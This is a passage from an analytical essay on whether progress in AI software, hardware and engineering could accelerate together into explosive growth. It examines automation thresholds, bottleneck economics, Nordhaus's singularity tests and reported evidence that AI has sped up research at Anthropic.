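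A third field makes the test easier to pass. If software, hardware and engineering each have an own effect of 0.7, with links of only 0.2 between every pair, the largest eigenvalue is 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.1, the same as for two fields with links of 0.4. This helps the case for the simultaneity assumption, because many weak connections can have the same effect as one decisive breakthrough.

However, fields can accelerate together without reaching their breakthroughs around the same time. Suppose that software's own effect is 0.9, hardware's is 0.5, and both links are 0.3. The largest eigenvalue is 1.06, so the pair accelerates. If software starts out doubling every two years and hardware every four, both growth rates rise by the same percentage from then on. In the equations, both fields reach infinity on the same date, about 58 years away. But software makes its first thousandfold gain after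 17 years and hardware after 29. If those gains counted as the breakthroughs, they would be 12 years apart and fail a five-year test.

### Why 13 per cent of tasks might be enough

To apply the condition to the real economy, Davidson and colleagues need the share of income that goes to labour, the returns to research in each sector and the share of tasks that AI does. They take their figures for the returns from past studies of research productivity and of progress in language models. According to their column, automating 13 per cent of tasks in every sector would be enough for explosive growth.

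A simplified version of the calculation, with round numbers, shows how the figure can be so low. If the automated share is *q* and the effective AI workforce (the number of chips times their quality times the efficiency of the software) grows by one per cent, research effort in each sector rises by *q* per cent. The table shows how much each route eventually adds to the AI workforce, assuming that labour earns 60 per cent of income and that spending on chips rises in line with output.

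| Route back to the AI workforce | Assumed returns to research | Gain, in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Better hardware | 5 | 5*q* |
| Better software | 1 | *q* |
| More output from AI work in production | none needed | *q* |
| More output from better technology elsewhere | one third | 0.56*q* |

The total is 7.56*q*. It exceeds the original one per cent, and the loop accelerates, once *q* is above 13.2 per cent.

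About two-thirds of the total comes from hardware, so the low threshold depends mostly on the record of Moore's law. If the returns to hardware research fell from five to one, the threshold would rise to 28 per cent. In the full model, automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of ordinary goods, and in the simplified version it does five times as much. But hardware research is harder to automate than software research.

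Growth speeds up considerably even below the threshold. The column reports that automating 8 per cent of tasks would double the economy's long-run growth rate. In the simplified version, each round at 8 per cent produces another round 0.6 times as large, so the rounds add up to 2.5 times the first (1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + …). Each extra per cent of automation raises growth more as the loop gets closer to sustaining itself.

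In a simulation based on recent trends in AI progress, a finite-time singularity occurs within six years if AI does all software research and 5 per cent of the tasks in other sectors. The six years begin when software research is fully automated, so the result does not predict a calendar date.

In the simplified table, full automation of software research contributes 1, which is exactly the threshold. The other routes, at 5 per cent automation each, add 0.33, so a small amount of automation elsewhere is enough to push the total past it. The result is fragile, because if the returns to software research were 0.6 instead of 1, the total would be 0.93 and there would be no explosion. Ho and Whitfill's correction for experimental compute put the returns at about that level or lower, but it assumed a fixed stock of chips. The stock grows in this model, so the correction is too severe here.

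The predicted date is even more sensitive to small changes. Davidson and colleagues warn that close to the threshold, output might take many decades to reach infinity. In the two-field example, links of 0.4 put the singularity 30 years away, while links of 0.31 put it about 290 years away, although both pass the test. Davidson and colleagues describe their findings as "a statement about possibility" and the six-year simulation as an illustrative calculation that leaves out bottlenecks.

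### Elasticities that fall

The 13 per cent figure is based on the assumption that doubling the number of AI workers always raises output by the same percentage, however scarce human workers become relative to them. Economists call this a Cobb–Douglas production function. It rules out the possibility that tasks only people can do will hold back the rest of production.

If such tasks do matter, the elasticities in the matrix shrink as AI workers multiply, because each extra worker contributes less. The largest eigenvalue might then start at 1.1 and fall below one. Davidson and colleagues consider these bottlenecks important but argue, as the main paper does, that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough.

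In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) tests this answer for AI research alone, with compute fixed. Even with unlimited AI workers, research output has a ceiling that depends on the share of tasks that still need people. With Tadepalli's elasticity of substitution of 0.61, halving that share raises the ceiling nearly sixfold. The outcome depends on whether the ceiling rises fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

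Tadepalli estimates the speed of automation from METR's time horizons. The estimated returns to automation are 3.45, well above the threshold of one, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.60 to 8.22. The returns to more efficient software, which supplies the AI workers, are only 1.07, with an interval from 0.45 to 2.52. Both have to exceed one, and they do in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations.

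This is moderately good support for the claim that rapid automation can overcome bottlenecks, but only in software. METR's tasks are done at a computer, so they don't measure how quickly machines are learning to install pipes in a chip factory. If the human share of that work shrinks slowly, the links through physical production will weaken even while those within software stay strong.

Cunningham and colleagues expect uneven automation to cause "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls. If training a model involves two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them, the total compute needed can fall by at most half. Some processes also have little room for improvement. For example, code that already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed can become at most twice as fast.

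Something similar may have happened across the whole economy. *Bottlenecks*, a paper by the economists Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and Christina Patterson, proposes that productivity growth became more uneven among the suppliers of American industries, and that this reduced the benefits that innovations in one industry brought to others. It proposes that this imbalance increasingly slowed growth between 1977 and 2007. A published comment on the paper objects that the imbalance does not explain the main changes in productivity growth since the Second World War, including the speed-up in the mid-1990s. If the paper is right despite this, a field that advances far ahead of its suppliers weakens the links through which it was supposed to speed up other fields.

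### Spillovers that take time

The equations also let an advance in one field help the others immediately. In practice, someone has to turn a better chip design into chips, install them and rewrite software to use them. This delay is decisive for a singularity, though it hardly matters for slow growth.

In the two-field example with links of 0.4, an advance in either field might take three years to affect the other. If both fields had been growing steadily beforehand, a thousandfold gain would then take about 16 years instead of 15. Growth would still accelerate, because the elasticities have not changed. After 30 years, when the version without the delay reaches infinity, both fields would be finite and doubling about every nine months. They would stay finite at every later date, because neither can reach infinity alone and each benefits only from the level the other had reached three years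 earlier.

This applies Ord's point about generation time to a network of fields. An eigenvalue above one is enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but not for a finite-time singularity unless the delays between fields shrink towards zero. The six-year result may therefore be a reasonable guide to how an acceleration starts but a poor guide to how it ends.

### Links that are hard to measure

The two-field example changes from fizzling to exploding at a link strength of 0.3, and nobody has measured the real values well. Economists usually study links between technologies with patents. *Technology networks* (2017), a study from the University of Bath, connected two fields when patents in one came before patents in the other, in the same region, more often than chance would explain. The pattern fits a growing core of fields that benefit one another, with different groups of fields moving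 in and out of the core over time. This supports the general idea that fields help one another, but one field's patents can also precede another's because both respond to the same demand at different speeds.

Counting patent citations is no better, since companies cite strategically, and patent law and examiners affect the numbers. *A new mapping of technological interdependence* (2023) avoids citations by analysing the text of 6.5 million American patent abstracts from 1976 to 2021. It covers 128 technology sectors and estimates how innovation in one responds to shocks in connected sectors.

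Better maps of this kind still don't measure what the matrix requires, which is how much faster chips improve when AI software is one per cent better. They count patents, and a count treats a new clip for a circuit board the same as a new kind of transistor. The data also end before language models did much engineering, so they can't include the link that matters most to the argument.

Progress in software may speed up other fields less than its pace suggests. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, which help AI to improve algorithms, from broad ones, which are useful in the wider economy. A system could become very good at tasks where a computer can check the answer quickly, such as making training code run faster, without getting much better at diagnosing a fault on a production line. Progress in software would then accelerate, but hardware and engineering would benefit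 little. Cunningham and colleagues think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

### From money to chips

Cunningham and colleagues also estimate how strong the feedback inside AI research is now. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. On their figures, progress would sustain itself if each extra point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 per cent. Engineers at Anthropic reported that using Claude made them about four times as productive, after a period in which the company's models had gained 16 points. That is roughly 9 per cent a point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is probably too high.

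So the research loop has at most about 60 per cent of the strength it needs, and the economic loops would have to supply the rest. Better AI brings in money, which pays for more compute and data. On the same figures, doubling training compute adds about four and a half points to the index. If the rest had to come from training compute alone, each point gained would have to raise a company's spending on that compute by 6 or 7 per cent. Each doubling of compute would then lead to a further increase of about a third.

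A rise of that size is plausible for a single company. AI companies' revenues have typically grown about threefold a year, though Cunningham and colleagues note that budgets depend more on investors' expectations than on current sales. This makes the loop faster than revenue alone would allow, but also easier to break, since investors can change their minds in a week.

A single buyer can double its order for chips without much effect on the price, but if every buyer does so while the factories are full, much of the extra money goes into higher prices. Cunningham and colleagues' condition with economic loops assumes that compute builds up in proportion to output. If doubling the money spent on chips raised the number delivered by only 40 per cent, the loop through compute would be about half as strong as the model implies.

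So far, investment has produced new hardware remarkably fast. The world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Part of that growth probably came from directing existing factories and budgets towards AI, which the industry can't keep doing indefinitely. Once AI chips take up most of the suitable capacity, further growth has to wait for new chip factories. Data centres face delays too, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American projects in the first three months of 2026.

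The loop through the whole economy is slower still. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives surveyed expected AI to raise output by 0.8 per cent over the next three years. They may well be underestimating the effect, but if they are roughly right, the extra output will pay for very few chips.

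Trammell and Korinek find that fully automating production, so that machines can make more machines, would raise growth dramatically even if people still did all the research. Automating research would speed up this transformation but might not be enough to cause it on its own. Forethought's researchers expect AI to automate production last, so the most powerful economic feedback loop would probably be the last to start.

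## Tasks that stay slow and hold back the rest

The fifth premise of the common-cause argument is that no essential task stays at human pace. Strong links between fields help little if every project still has to wait for something that people do at their usual speed. Economists studied how slow tasks affect growth decades before they applied the idea to AI, and some now expect such tasks to delay an explosion until the second half of the century or later.

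### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the American economist William Baumol noticed that the industries that improve fastest often shrink as a share of the economy. Farms and factories produce far more per worker than before, so their products have become cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. A string quartet can't play Beethoven any faster than in 1826, but its members expect their pay to keep up with everyone else's. So costs rise in the slow industries, which take a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

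Suppose that half of a country's workers make goods and half provide care, and that people always want the two in the same proportion. Productivity doubles every ten years in goods and never changes in care. Output of both grows by 33 per cent in the first decade, 20 per cent in the second and 11 per cent in the third, by which time 89 per cent of workers provide care. Total output can never double, however productive goods production becomes.

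*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) treats AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation and argues that growth depends on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". Automation gives machines more of the tasks, but falling prices reduce the income from each of those tasks. The two effects can balance, which may explain why growth in rich countries has stayed fairly steady through 150 years of automation. The paper also notes that growth could explode if AI took over every task in producing both goods and ideas.

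### The value of infinite software

Charles Jones, whose growth equation underlies most models of a software explosion, calls the slow tasks weak links. In slides for a talk, Jones (2025) points out that a firm has to obtain its materials, control quality and deliver on time, and that failing at one of these can spoil good work on the others. Michael Kremer built a model on the same idea in 1993 and named it after the O-rings, the rubber seals whose failure in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

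In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) observes that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but nobody is 100 million times more productive. A computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert. In a talk with the same title, Jones (2026) showed that information technology has stayed below 5 per cent of American output since the 1980s because its price fell as fast as its use spread.

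Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much output would rise if machines did some of today's tasks with infinite productivity. If those tasks account for a share *s* of GDP, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

The table applies the formula to three cases. Software makes up about 2 per cent of American GDP. For cognitive work, Jones and Tonetti use half of all labour income, or about a third of GDP.

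| Tasks with infinite productivity | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% more output | 2% more | 6% more |
| Cognitive work (33%) | 19% more | 50% more | 3.4 times as much |
| Nearly everything (95%) | 3.6 times as much | 20 times | 8,000 times |

With Jones and Tonetti's preferred elasticity of 0.3, even infinite productivity in every office job would raise output by less than a fifth. The last row shows how much this estimate depends on the elasticity, which nobody has measured for a mostly automated economy.

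The formula also holds output in the remaining tasks fixed, as if office staff who lost their jobs did nothing afterwards. If all the people and equipment freed by automation could move to the remaining tasks and work equally well there, the gain from automating cognitive work would be 78 per cent instead of 19. An accountant may not work as well as an electrician, so the true figure is probably between the two. Either gain would be very large, but it would happen only once.

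### An explosion that takes decades

Lasting growth requires machines to keep taking over new tasks. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks after 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, total factor productivity would have grown at least 87 per cent less by 2023.

The weakest part of this estimate is the record of which tasks machines took over and when. Jones and Tonetti got it by asking ChatGPT, and they call the measurement "heroic". By their estimate, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the average task. If automation was half as fast as ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points.

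Jones and Tonetti then simulate a future with a feedback loop in which new ideas improve machines, and the machines take over more tasks, including some of the work of producing ideas. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth in income per person rises from 2 per cent a year to only 2.5 per cent by 2075. Income in 2060 is 13 per cent higher than it would have been without the acceleration. In an earlier draft, they put that gain at 19 per cent, and they still describe their numbers as preliminary.

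In the other simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6 per cent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent by 2040. Income becomes infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. In his talk in May 2026, Jones gave a newer version in which growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040.

If people must always do 3 per cent of the tasks, growth eventually falls to about half a per cent a year, the rate at which Jones and Tonetti assume people improve at their own work. If automation continues at its historical pace, growth looks the same for the next 75 years whether it later explodes or falls to this rate. Ordinary growth statistics therefore can't yet show whether people will always have to do some tasks.

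### A growth spurt that stalls

Weak links also exist inside AI research, where they can cause the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues expect. In their example, training needs two processes, and the costs of computing them add up:

1/*A* = 1/*A*₁ + 1/*A*₂.

Here *A*₁ and *A*₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes, and *A* is the efficiency of the whole. If both start at 1, each run uses two units of compute and *A* is 0.5. Suppose AI can improve only the second process. A tenfold gain there cuts compute use to 1.1 units and raises *A* to 0.91. A hundredfold gain raises it to 0.99, and an unlimited gain to 1.

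At the start, making the second process 1 per cent more efficient makes the whole about 0.5 per cent more efficient. After the tenfold gain, another 1 per cent adds only 0.09 per cent, and after the hundredfold gain only 0.01 per cent. The feedback loop weakens at the same rate, because the AI benefits less from each improvement it makes to the second process. Progress could therefore meet every test for self-sustaining acceleration at first and still stall before total efficiency doubled.

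Rapid progress can resume if AI learns to improve the first process. Testing a new network design takes far more resources than checking whether code runs faster, so design and the compute for experiments may become the next bottlenecks.

### Better researchers, but not better nurses

AI research could also keep accelerating with little effect elsewhere, because the software loop needs only what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow capabilities, not the broad ones that raise output in the wider economy. An AI system that writes better training code can help produce a successor that writes still better code, even if neither can run a hospital ward.

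Whether broad capabilities also accelerate depends on how much they benefit from each algorithmic improvement, and on whether that benefit shrinks. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency makes AI 20 per cent more useful to hospitals, the second 10 per cent, the third 5 per cent, with the gain continuing to halve each time. AI would never become more than 46 per cent more useful to hospitals than it was at the start, however many doublings followed and however quickly they came.

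The benefits could shrink in this way because computers already beat people at many well-defined problems, and improving an algorithm is often a well-defined problem. Nursing has fewer clear measures of success and much less data. Cunningham and colleagues admit that their division is too simple. A narrow acceleration would probably also include a good deal of mathematics and programming, and its methods might later spread to work that is harder to check.

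A narrow acceleration would count as a software breakthrough, since AI systems would be doing the work of the researchers who improve them. Chip design might benefit fairly soon, because it contains many problems whose solutions a computer can score. Installing and repairing the machines in a chip factory would benefit much less.

### Nordhaus's tests

If the whole economy were approaching a singularity, signs of it should appear in economic statistics. In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2015), William Nordhaus set out what those signs would be and looked for them in American data. He counts growth above 20 per cent a year as a singularity.

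His main theoretical result is that the effect of cheaper computing on growth depends on how readily information can replace other things, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. People still need food, and factories need energy and materials as well as data. If the elasticity is above one, cheaper computing raises growth, perhaps enormously. If it is below one, even very rapid progress in computing eventually stops mattering to the economy.

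| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Spending moves towards fast-improving industries | No |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No: it averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and drifted slightly down |
| Owners of capital receive a growing share of income | Yes: almost half a percentage point more each year since 2000 |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | No: the fall slowed from 1.5% a year in the 1990s to 0.5% |
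| Capital grows much faster than output | No: it grew slightly more slowly |
| Information technology and research make up more of the capital stock | Yes, but slowly: software went from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 |
| Wages grow faster | No: growth slowed from 2% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% |

Five of the seven tests were negative. Nordhaus extended the trends in the two positive ones and concluded that a singularity was about a century or more away. Overcoming Bias' *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post about the study, adds that the best estimates put the elasticity between labour and capital below one, which would rule out this route. It also notes that other economic models of a singularity are possible.

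The tests are better for describing the past than for predicting an acceleration. In one of Nordhaus's simulations, machines improve by 10 per cent a year and the elasticity is 1.25. Growth takes about 70 years to go "off the charts", so someone who extended the early trend in a straight line would badly misjudge the date. His data also end before modern AI had much economic effect. Every test covers the whole economy, so an acceleration inside a few AI companies could go a long way before it showed up in the results.

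### Adoption, testing and institutions

Some tasks stay slow because organisations and laws change slowly, even when a machine could do the work. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that these limits will determine how quickly AI's effects arrive. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so they expect large effects that take decades.

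Inventing a method, turning it into products, and getting people and organisations to use those products well are separate stages. Fast progress in the laboratory can speed up the first stage without much effect on the last. Factories, for example, gained little from electric motors at first because they had to reorganise their buildings and work to suit the new source of power. The full productivity gains came about 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first power station.

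Testing takes longest where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a program that the health software company Epic sold to hospitals for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in the company's own tests, but in use it missed two-thirds of cases and raised many false alarms. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which often meant the doctor already suspected an infection. The only way to discover how badly the program worked in hospitals was to observe it there.

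Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) likewise counts organisational and political change among the possible weak links, and adds that AI will not create more land. These arguments apply much better to hospitals and building sites than to AI companies. An AI company can give its researchers a new model on the day it finishes training, without asking a regulator or retraining a national workforce. Slow institutions therefore do little to slow software, but they could delay factories and power lines for years, which makes the three breakthroughs less likely to arrive together.

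### Ways around a slow task

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces much of the disagreement about growth to how seriously each side takes bottlenecks. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), an optimistic reply to Jones, Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. That is more than twice the rate in Jones's fastest simulation, mainly because Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones does.

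The simplest reply to the weak-link argument is that machines will take over the slow tasks too. Machines have often taken over such tasks before, including the work of lift operators and typists, though sometimes after long delays. Jones gives the example of self-driving cars, which completed a desert race held by the US defence research agency DARPA in 2005. More than 20 years later, people still do most of the world's driving.

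Engineers can also find faster substitutes for slow tasks. Chip makers test whether a chip will last ten years by running samples at high temperature, which speeds up ageing and gives a usable answer in about six weeks. An inspector who has approved the design of a factory-made building may not have to examine every copy as closely. But people need to know which shortcuts are safe, and a new material may age in ways that heat does not speed up.

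Sometimes a task disappears. Developing film still takes time, but most photographers no longer need to do it. Jones and Tonetti's model cannot directly represent this because it contains a fixed list of tasks that people have always had to do. They treat a new method as a better way of doing an old task, as when a tractor replaces an ox and plough. That works well for ploughing, but a fixed list may exaggerate how long a bottleneck lasts when inventors can redesign the whole product.

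### How fast is fast enough

Davidson and colleagues, whose simulation produced a singularity within six years, conclude that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances "sufficiently fast". A simple weak-link model shows what that requires. Let *h* be the share of tasks that only people can do, and suppose that machines do all the others in unlimited amounts. A fixed number of people can then concentrate on the human tasks, and total output is proportional to

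*h*^(−1/(1 − σ)).

With an elasticity of 0.3, output multiplies by 2.7 each time the human share halves. If the human share stops shrinking, output stops growing, even though the machines are already unlimited.

In research, output must also grow quickly enough to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas. Progress therefore accelerates only if

percentage rate at which *h* falls > ((1 − σ)/*r*) × growth rate of the technology,

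where *r* is the returns to research. For AI software, Tadepalli's elasticity of 0.61 and Forethought's central *r* of 1.2 make the fraction on the right about 0.33. Each time software efficiency doubles, the human share of research tasks must then fall by more than a fifth. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, the share has to halve about every 14 months, and it has to fall faster still as progress speeds up.

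For the economy as a whole, Jones and Tonetti's condition works out at a much lower rate. With an elasticity of 0.3, initial output growth of 3 per cent a year and people improving at their own tasks by 0.5 per cent a year, the threshold is

(1 − 0.3) × (3 − 0.5) = 1.75 per cent.

If machines initially take over more than 1.75 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year, growth eventually explodes, unless some tasks always need people. The historical rate in American business is 1.7 per cent, but the way Jones and Tonetti measured automation makes it impossible to tell whether the true rate is above or below the threshold.

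An explosion can take decades even after automation passes that threshold. It does in the simulation based on the computer industry, where automation starts at 4 per cent a year, more than twice the threshold. In the same model, if labour's share of income stays constant, income can grow by 10 per cent a year only if the set of tasks done by humans halves about every 11 years. Growth of 30 per cent a year requires the set to halve in just under four years. For income to double every year, roughly the pace at which Binder thinks robots could expand industry, the set would have to halve every 17 months.

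The fifth premise is therefore stricter than it needs to be. Some essential tasks can stay at human pace for a while if their number shrinks quickly enough. AI companies might reduce the human share of software research that fast, because they control the work and can check much of it on a computer. The same rate in factory construction would mean repeatedly halving the work of electricians, inspectors and pipe fitters within a few years, and no country has automated physical work that quickly.

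Weak links could still bring the breakthroughs closer together if they are fixed late. In the example from Cunningham and colleagues, suppose the second process has already improved a thousandfold while the first has stayed at 1. Overall efficiency is then just below 1. Making the first process ten times as efficient now makes the whole almost ten times as efficient, whereas the same improvement at the beginning would not have doubled it. As with a hardware overhang, earlier progress that had seemed wasted suddenly becomes useful. This would bring software, hardware and engineering forward together only if the same slow task held back all three. A shortage of electricity could do that, but delays in lithography mainly affect chips, and a lack of skilled robots mainly affects construction.

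## Whether the three are advancing together now

By late 2026, AI had clearly begun to speed up software research in at least one leading company. The amount of hardware was also growing very fast, but mainly because companies were buying more of it, and the pace of physical engineering had hardly changed. Much of the evidence comes from the AI companies, which decide what to publish. *When AI Builds AI*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, says outsiders depend almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

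### How fast software is improving

Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute a company needs to train a model of a given ability. If a model that took 300 chips to train last year takes 100 this year, efficiency has tripled. Cunningham and colleagues collected the first five estimates in the table. The last comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*.

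| What researchers measured | Gain per year | Time to halve the compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of small models | 1.5-fold | 21 months |
| Pre-training of the largest models | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Pre-training, from a 2024 study | 3-fold | 8 months |
| The whole training process, lower estimate | 3.5-fold | 7 months |
| The whole training process, higher estimate | 10-fold | under 4 months |
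| Catching up with an existing level of ability | 60-fold | 2 months |

Pre-training is the first and usually the largest phase of training, in which a model learns from a vast collection of text. The whole process also includes later training on particular skills, where companies have recently made large gains. The tenfold figure is from Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a review published in February 2026. Estimates in the middle of the range can look more certain than they are. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post from the same month, lists three estimates with halving times of six to eight months, but one of them is a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei.

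MIRI's estimate is much higher partly because it measures how quickly followers catch up. For each level of ability, MIRI picks out the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, fits a line through them, and then averages the lines using subjective weights. A follower can copy published methods or train on a stronger model's answers, and MIRI does not count the stronger model's compute. The leading models may therefore be improving much more slowly than 60-fold a year.

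The difference between small and large models matters more for the simultaneity assumption. An earlier study found that algorithms made pre-training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. To find the source of that gain, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues removed the main innovations from small models and measured the effect in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. Those innovations explained less than a tenfold gain, and the team estimated that all the others explained less than another tenfold. That left a gain of at least 220-fold, much of which appeared only when companies trained with a lot of compute.

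Researchers usually calculate algorithmic progress as the improvement that growth in compute does not explain. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example of how this can mislead. Suppose that capability equals compute multiplied by the smaller of compute and algorithmic quality. If both are 10, capability is 100. Raising algorithmic quality to 1,000 changes nothing, but raising compute to 1,000 as well brings capability to a million. If capability worked this way, progress in software would stop soon after progress in hardware did.

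They also suggest why the real dependence may be weaker. Companies have been adding compute rapidly, so their researchers have had good reason to look for methods that work best at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, the researchers would probably look for different methods, and might find them.

### Anthropic's doubled pace

General measures of capability have sped up too. The best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by about 8 points a year until early 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI, which compiles the index. Automated AI researchers can't have caused much of that change. As late as February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster.

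A second acceleration may have begun in late 2025. METR staff examined internal data at Anthropic and interviewed its employees from August to October 2026 for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the most thorough outside study of its kind. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the company's progress in that year would have taken about two years.

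METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the change. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI, but called that figure very uncertain. METR also warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Either could make the acceleration look larger than it was.

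Other analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including models from every developer gave 1.4 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The choice of models matters because the clearest evidence comes from models Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that someone looking only at public models could reasonably see one jump and otherwise steady progress.

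Outsiders can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes a statement from Sam McCandlish, one of the company's founders, who defended the redactions by saying that the details could help others to speed up. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR concluded that Anthropic's public risk report in August had understated the acceleration.

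According to Anthropic's own figures, reported by Chan and colleagues, the share of its AI research and development that Claude carried out with only high-level human supervision rose from about 1 per cent in early 2026 to 26 per cent in August. Anthropic acknowledged that it had used its own models to make the ratings, and models may overrate work by similar models. The share of important tasks may also differ from the share of all tasks. Infobae reports that employees told METR that research still advanced mainly with AI as an assistant. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own.

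The amount of code has grown far more than progress has. Engineers at Anthropic merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and Claude wrote most of them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review had become the bottleneck. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that on about 8 per cent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, contributors to Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, merged code that would have taken very high effort. The figure was 2 per cent a year earlier.

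In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff estimated that the latest internal model made them up to 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, but a twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with the company moving twice as fast. If AI made 55 per cent of the work 12 times as fast and did not speed up the rest, the work as a whole would go about twice as fast. Even if that 55 per cent took no time at all, the whole would go only about 2.2 times as fast.

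### Nine per cent where fifteen is needed

AI research can double its pace and still need more staff and chips to keep accelerating. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how far it was from being able to keep accelerating without them. They multiplied three numbers, and if the product is above one, progress sustains its own acceleration.

The first number is the returns to research, which they calculate as ln 3/ln 3, or 1, by assuming that algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both triple every year. The second, ε, is the proportion by which research productivity rises when models gain one point on the Epoch index.

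The third is the effect of better algorithms on the index. Across past models, scores rise by about 6.5 points each time training compute grows 2.7-fold, which is one unit on a natural logarithmic scale. Cunningham and colleagues assume that a gain in algorithmic efficiency has the same effect as an equal gain in compute. The condition is then

1 × ε × 6.5 > 1,

so ε has to exceed 0.154, or about 15 per cent a point.

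The estimate of 9 per cent spreads the fourfold gain that Anthropic's engineers reported over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.8, with the same percentage increase for each point. It assumes that AI did not yet make engineers more productive when Claude 3.7 Sonnet was released.

Both percentages depend heavily on the inputs. The table changes one assumption at a time.

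| Assumption | Needed per point | Estimated per point |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues' figures | 15% | 9% |
| Algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year | 7% | 9% |
| Research inputs grow fivefold a year | 23% | 9% |
| Engineers are only twice as productive | 15% | 4% |
| Engineers' work is a third of research | 15% | 3% |

The second row uses the highest estimate for the whole training process, and it alone moves AI research past the threshold. The third row is hypothetical, but OpenAI has said that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI grew 100-fold in six months, so inputs may be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. The fourth row uses the top of the range of gains, 1.4 to 2 times, that technical workers reported in a METR survey. The last row reflects an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing models.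 If chips make up the rest, faster engineers speed up only part of the research.

The fourfold gain is probably the weakest input. It comes from a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8, so the two figures may not be comparable. People are also poor judges of their own productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

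Another method doesn't rely on asking staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite older research implying that a model one point better is worth as much as having 16 to 35 per cent more copies of the previous one. More AI labour helps research in proportion to its share of research spending. At 35 per cent, a company would need to spend about half its research budget on running AI systems to reach the threshold, while at 16 per cent even the whole budget would fall slightly short. No company has published what share of its research budget it spends this way.

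Some experiments suggest that the returns to AI labour fall quickly. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but progress nearly stopped after they spent a few thousand dollars. People kept finding improvements for about $2,500 for each 1 per cent gain in speed.

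The 9 per cent is also an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues think the current value is higher and rising. In the Anthropic polls, which METR distrusted, the reported gain doubled within a few months, between Mythos 5 and the latest internal model. That doubling would meet the 15 per cent threshold if the newer model were no more than five points better.

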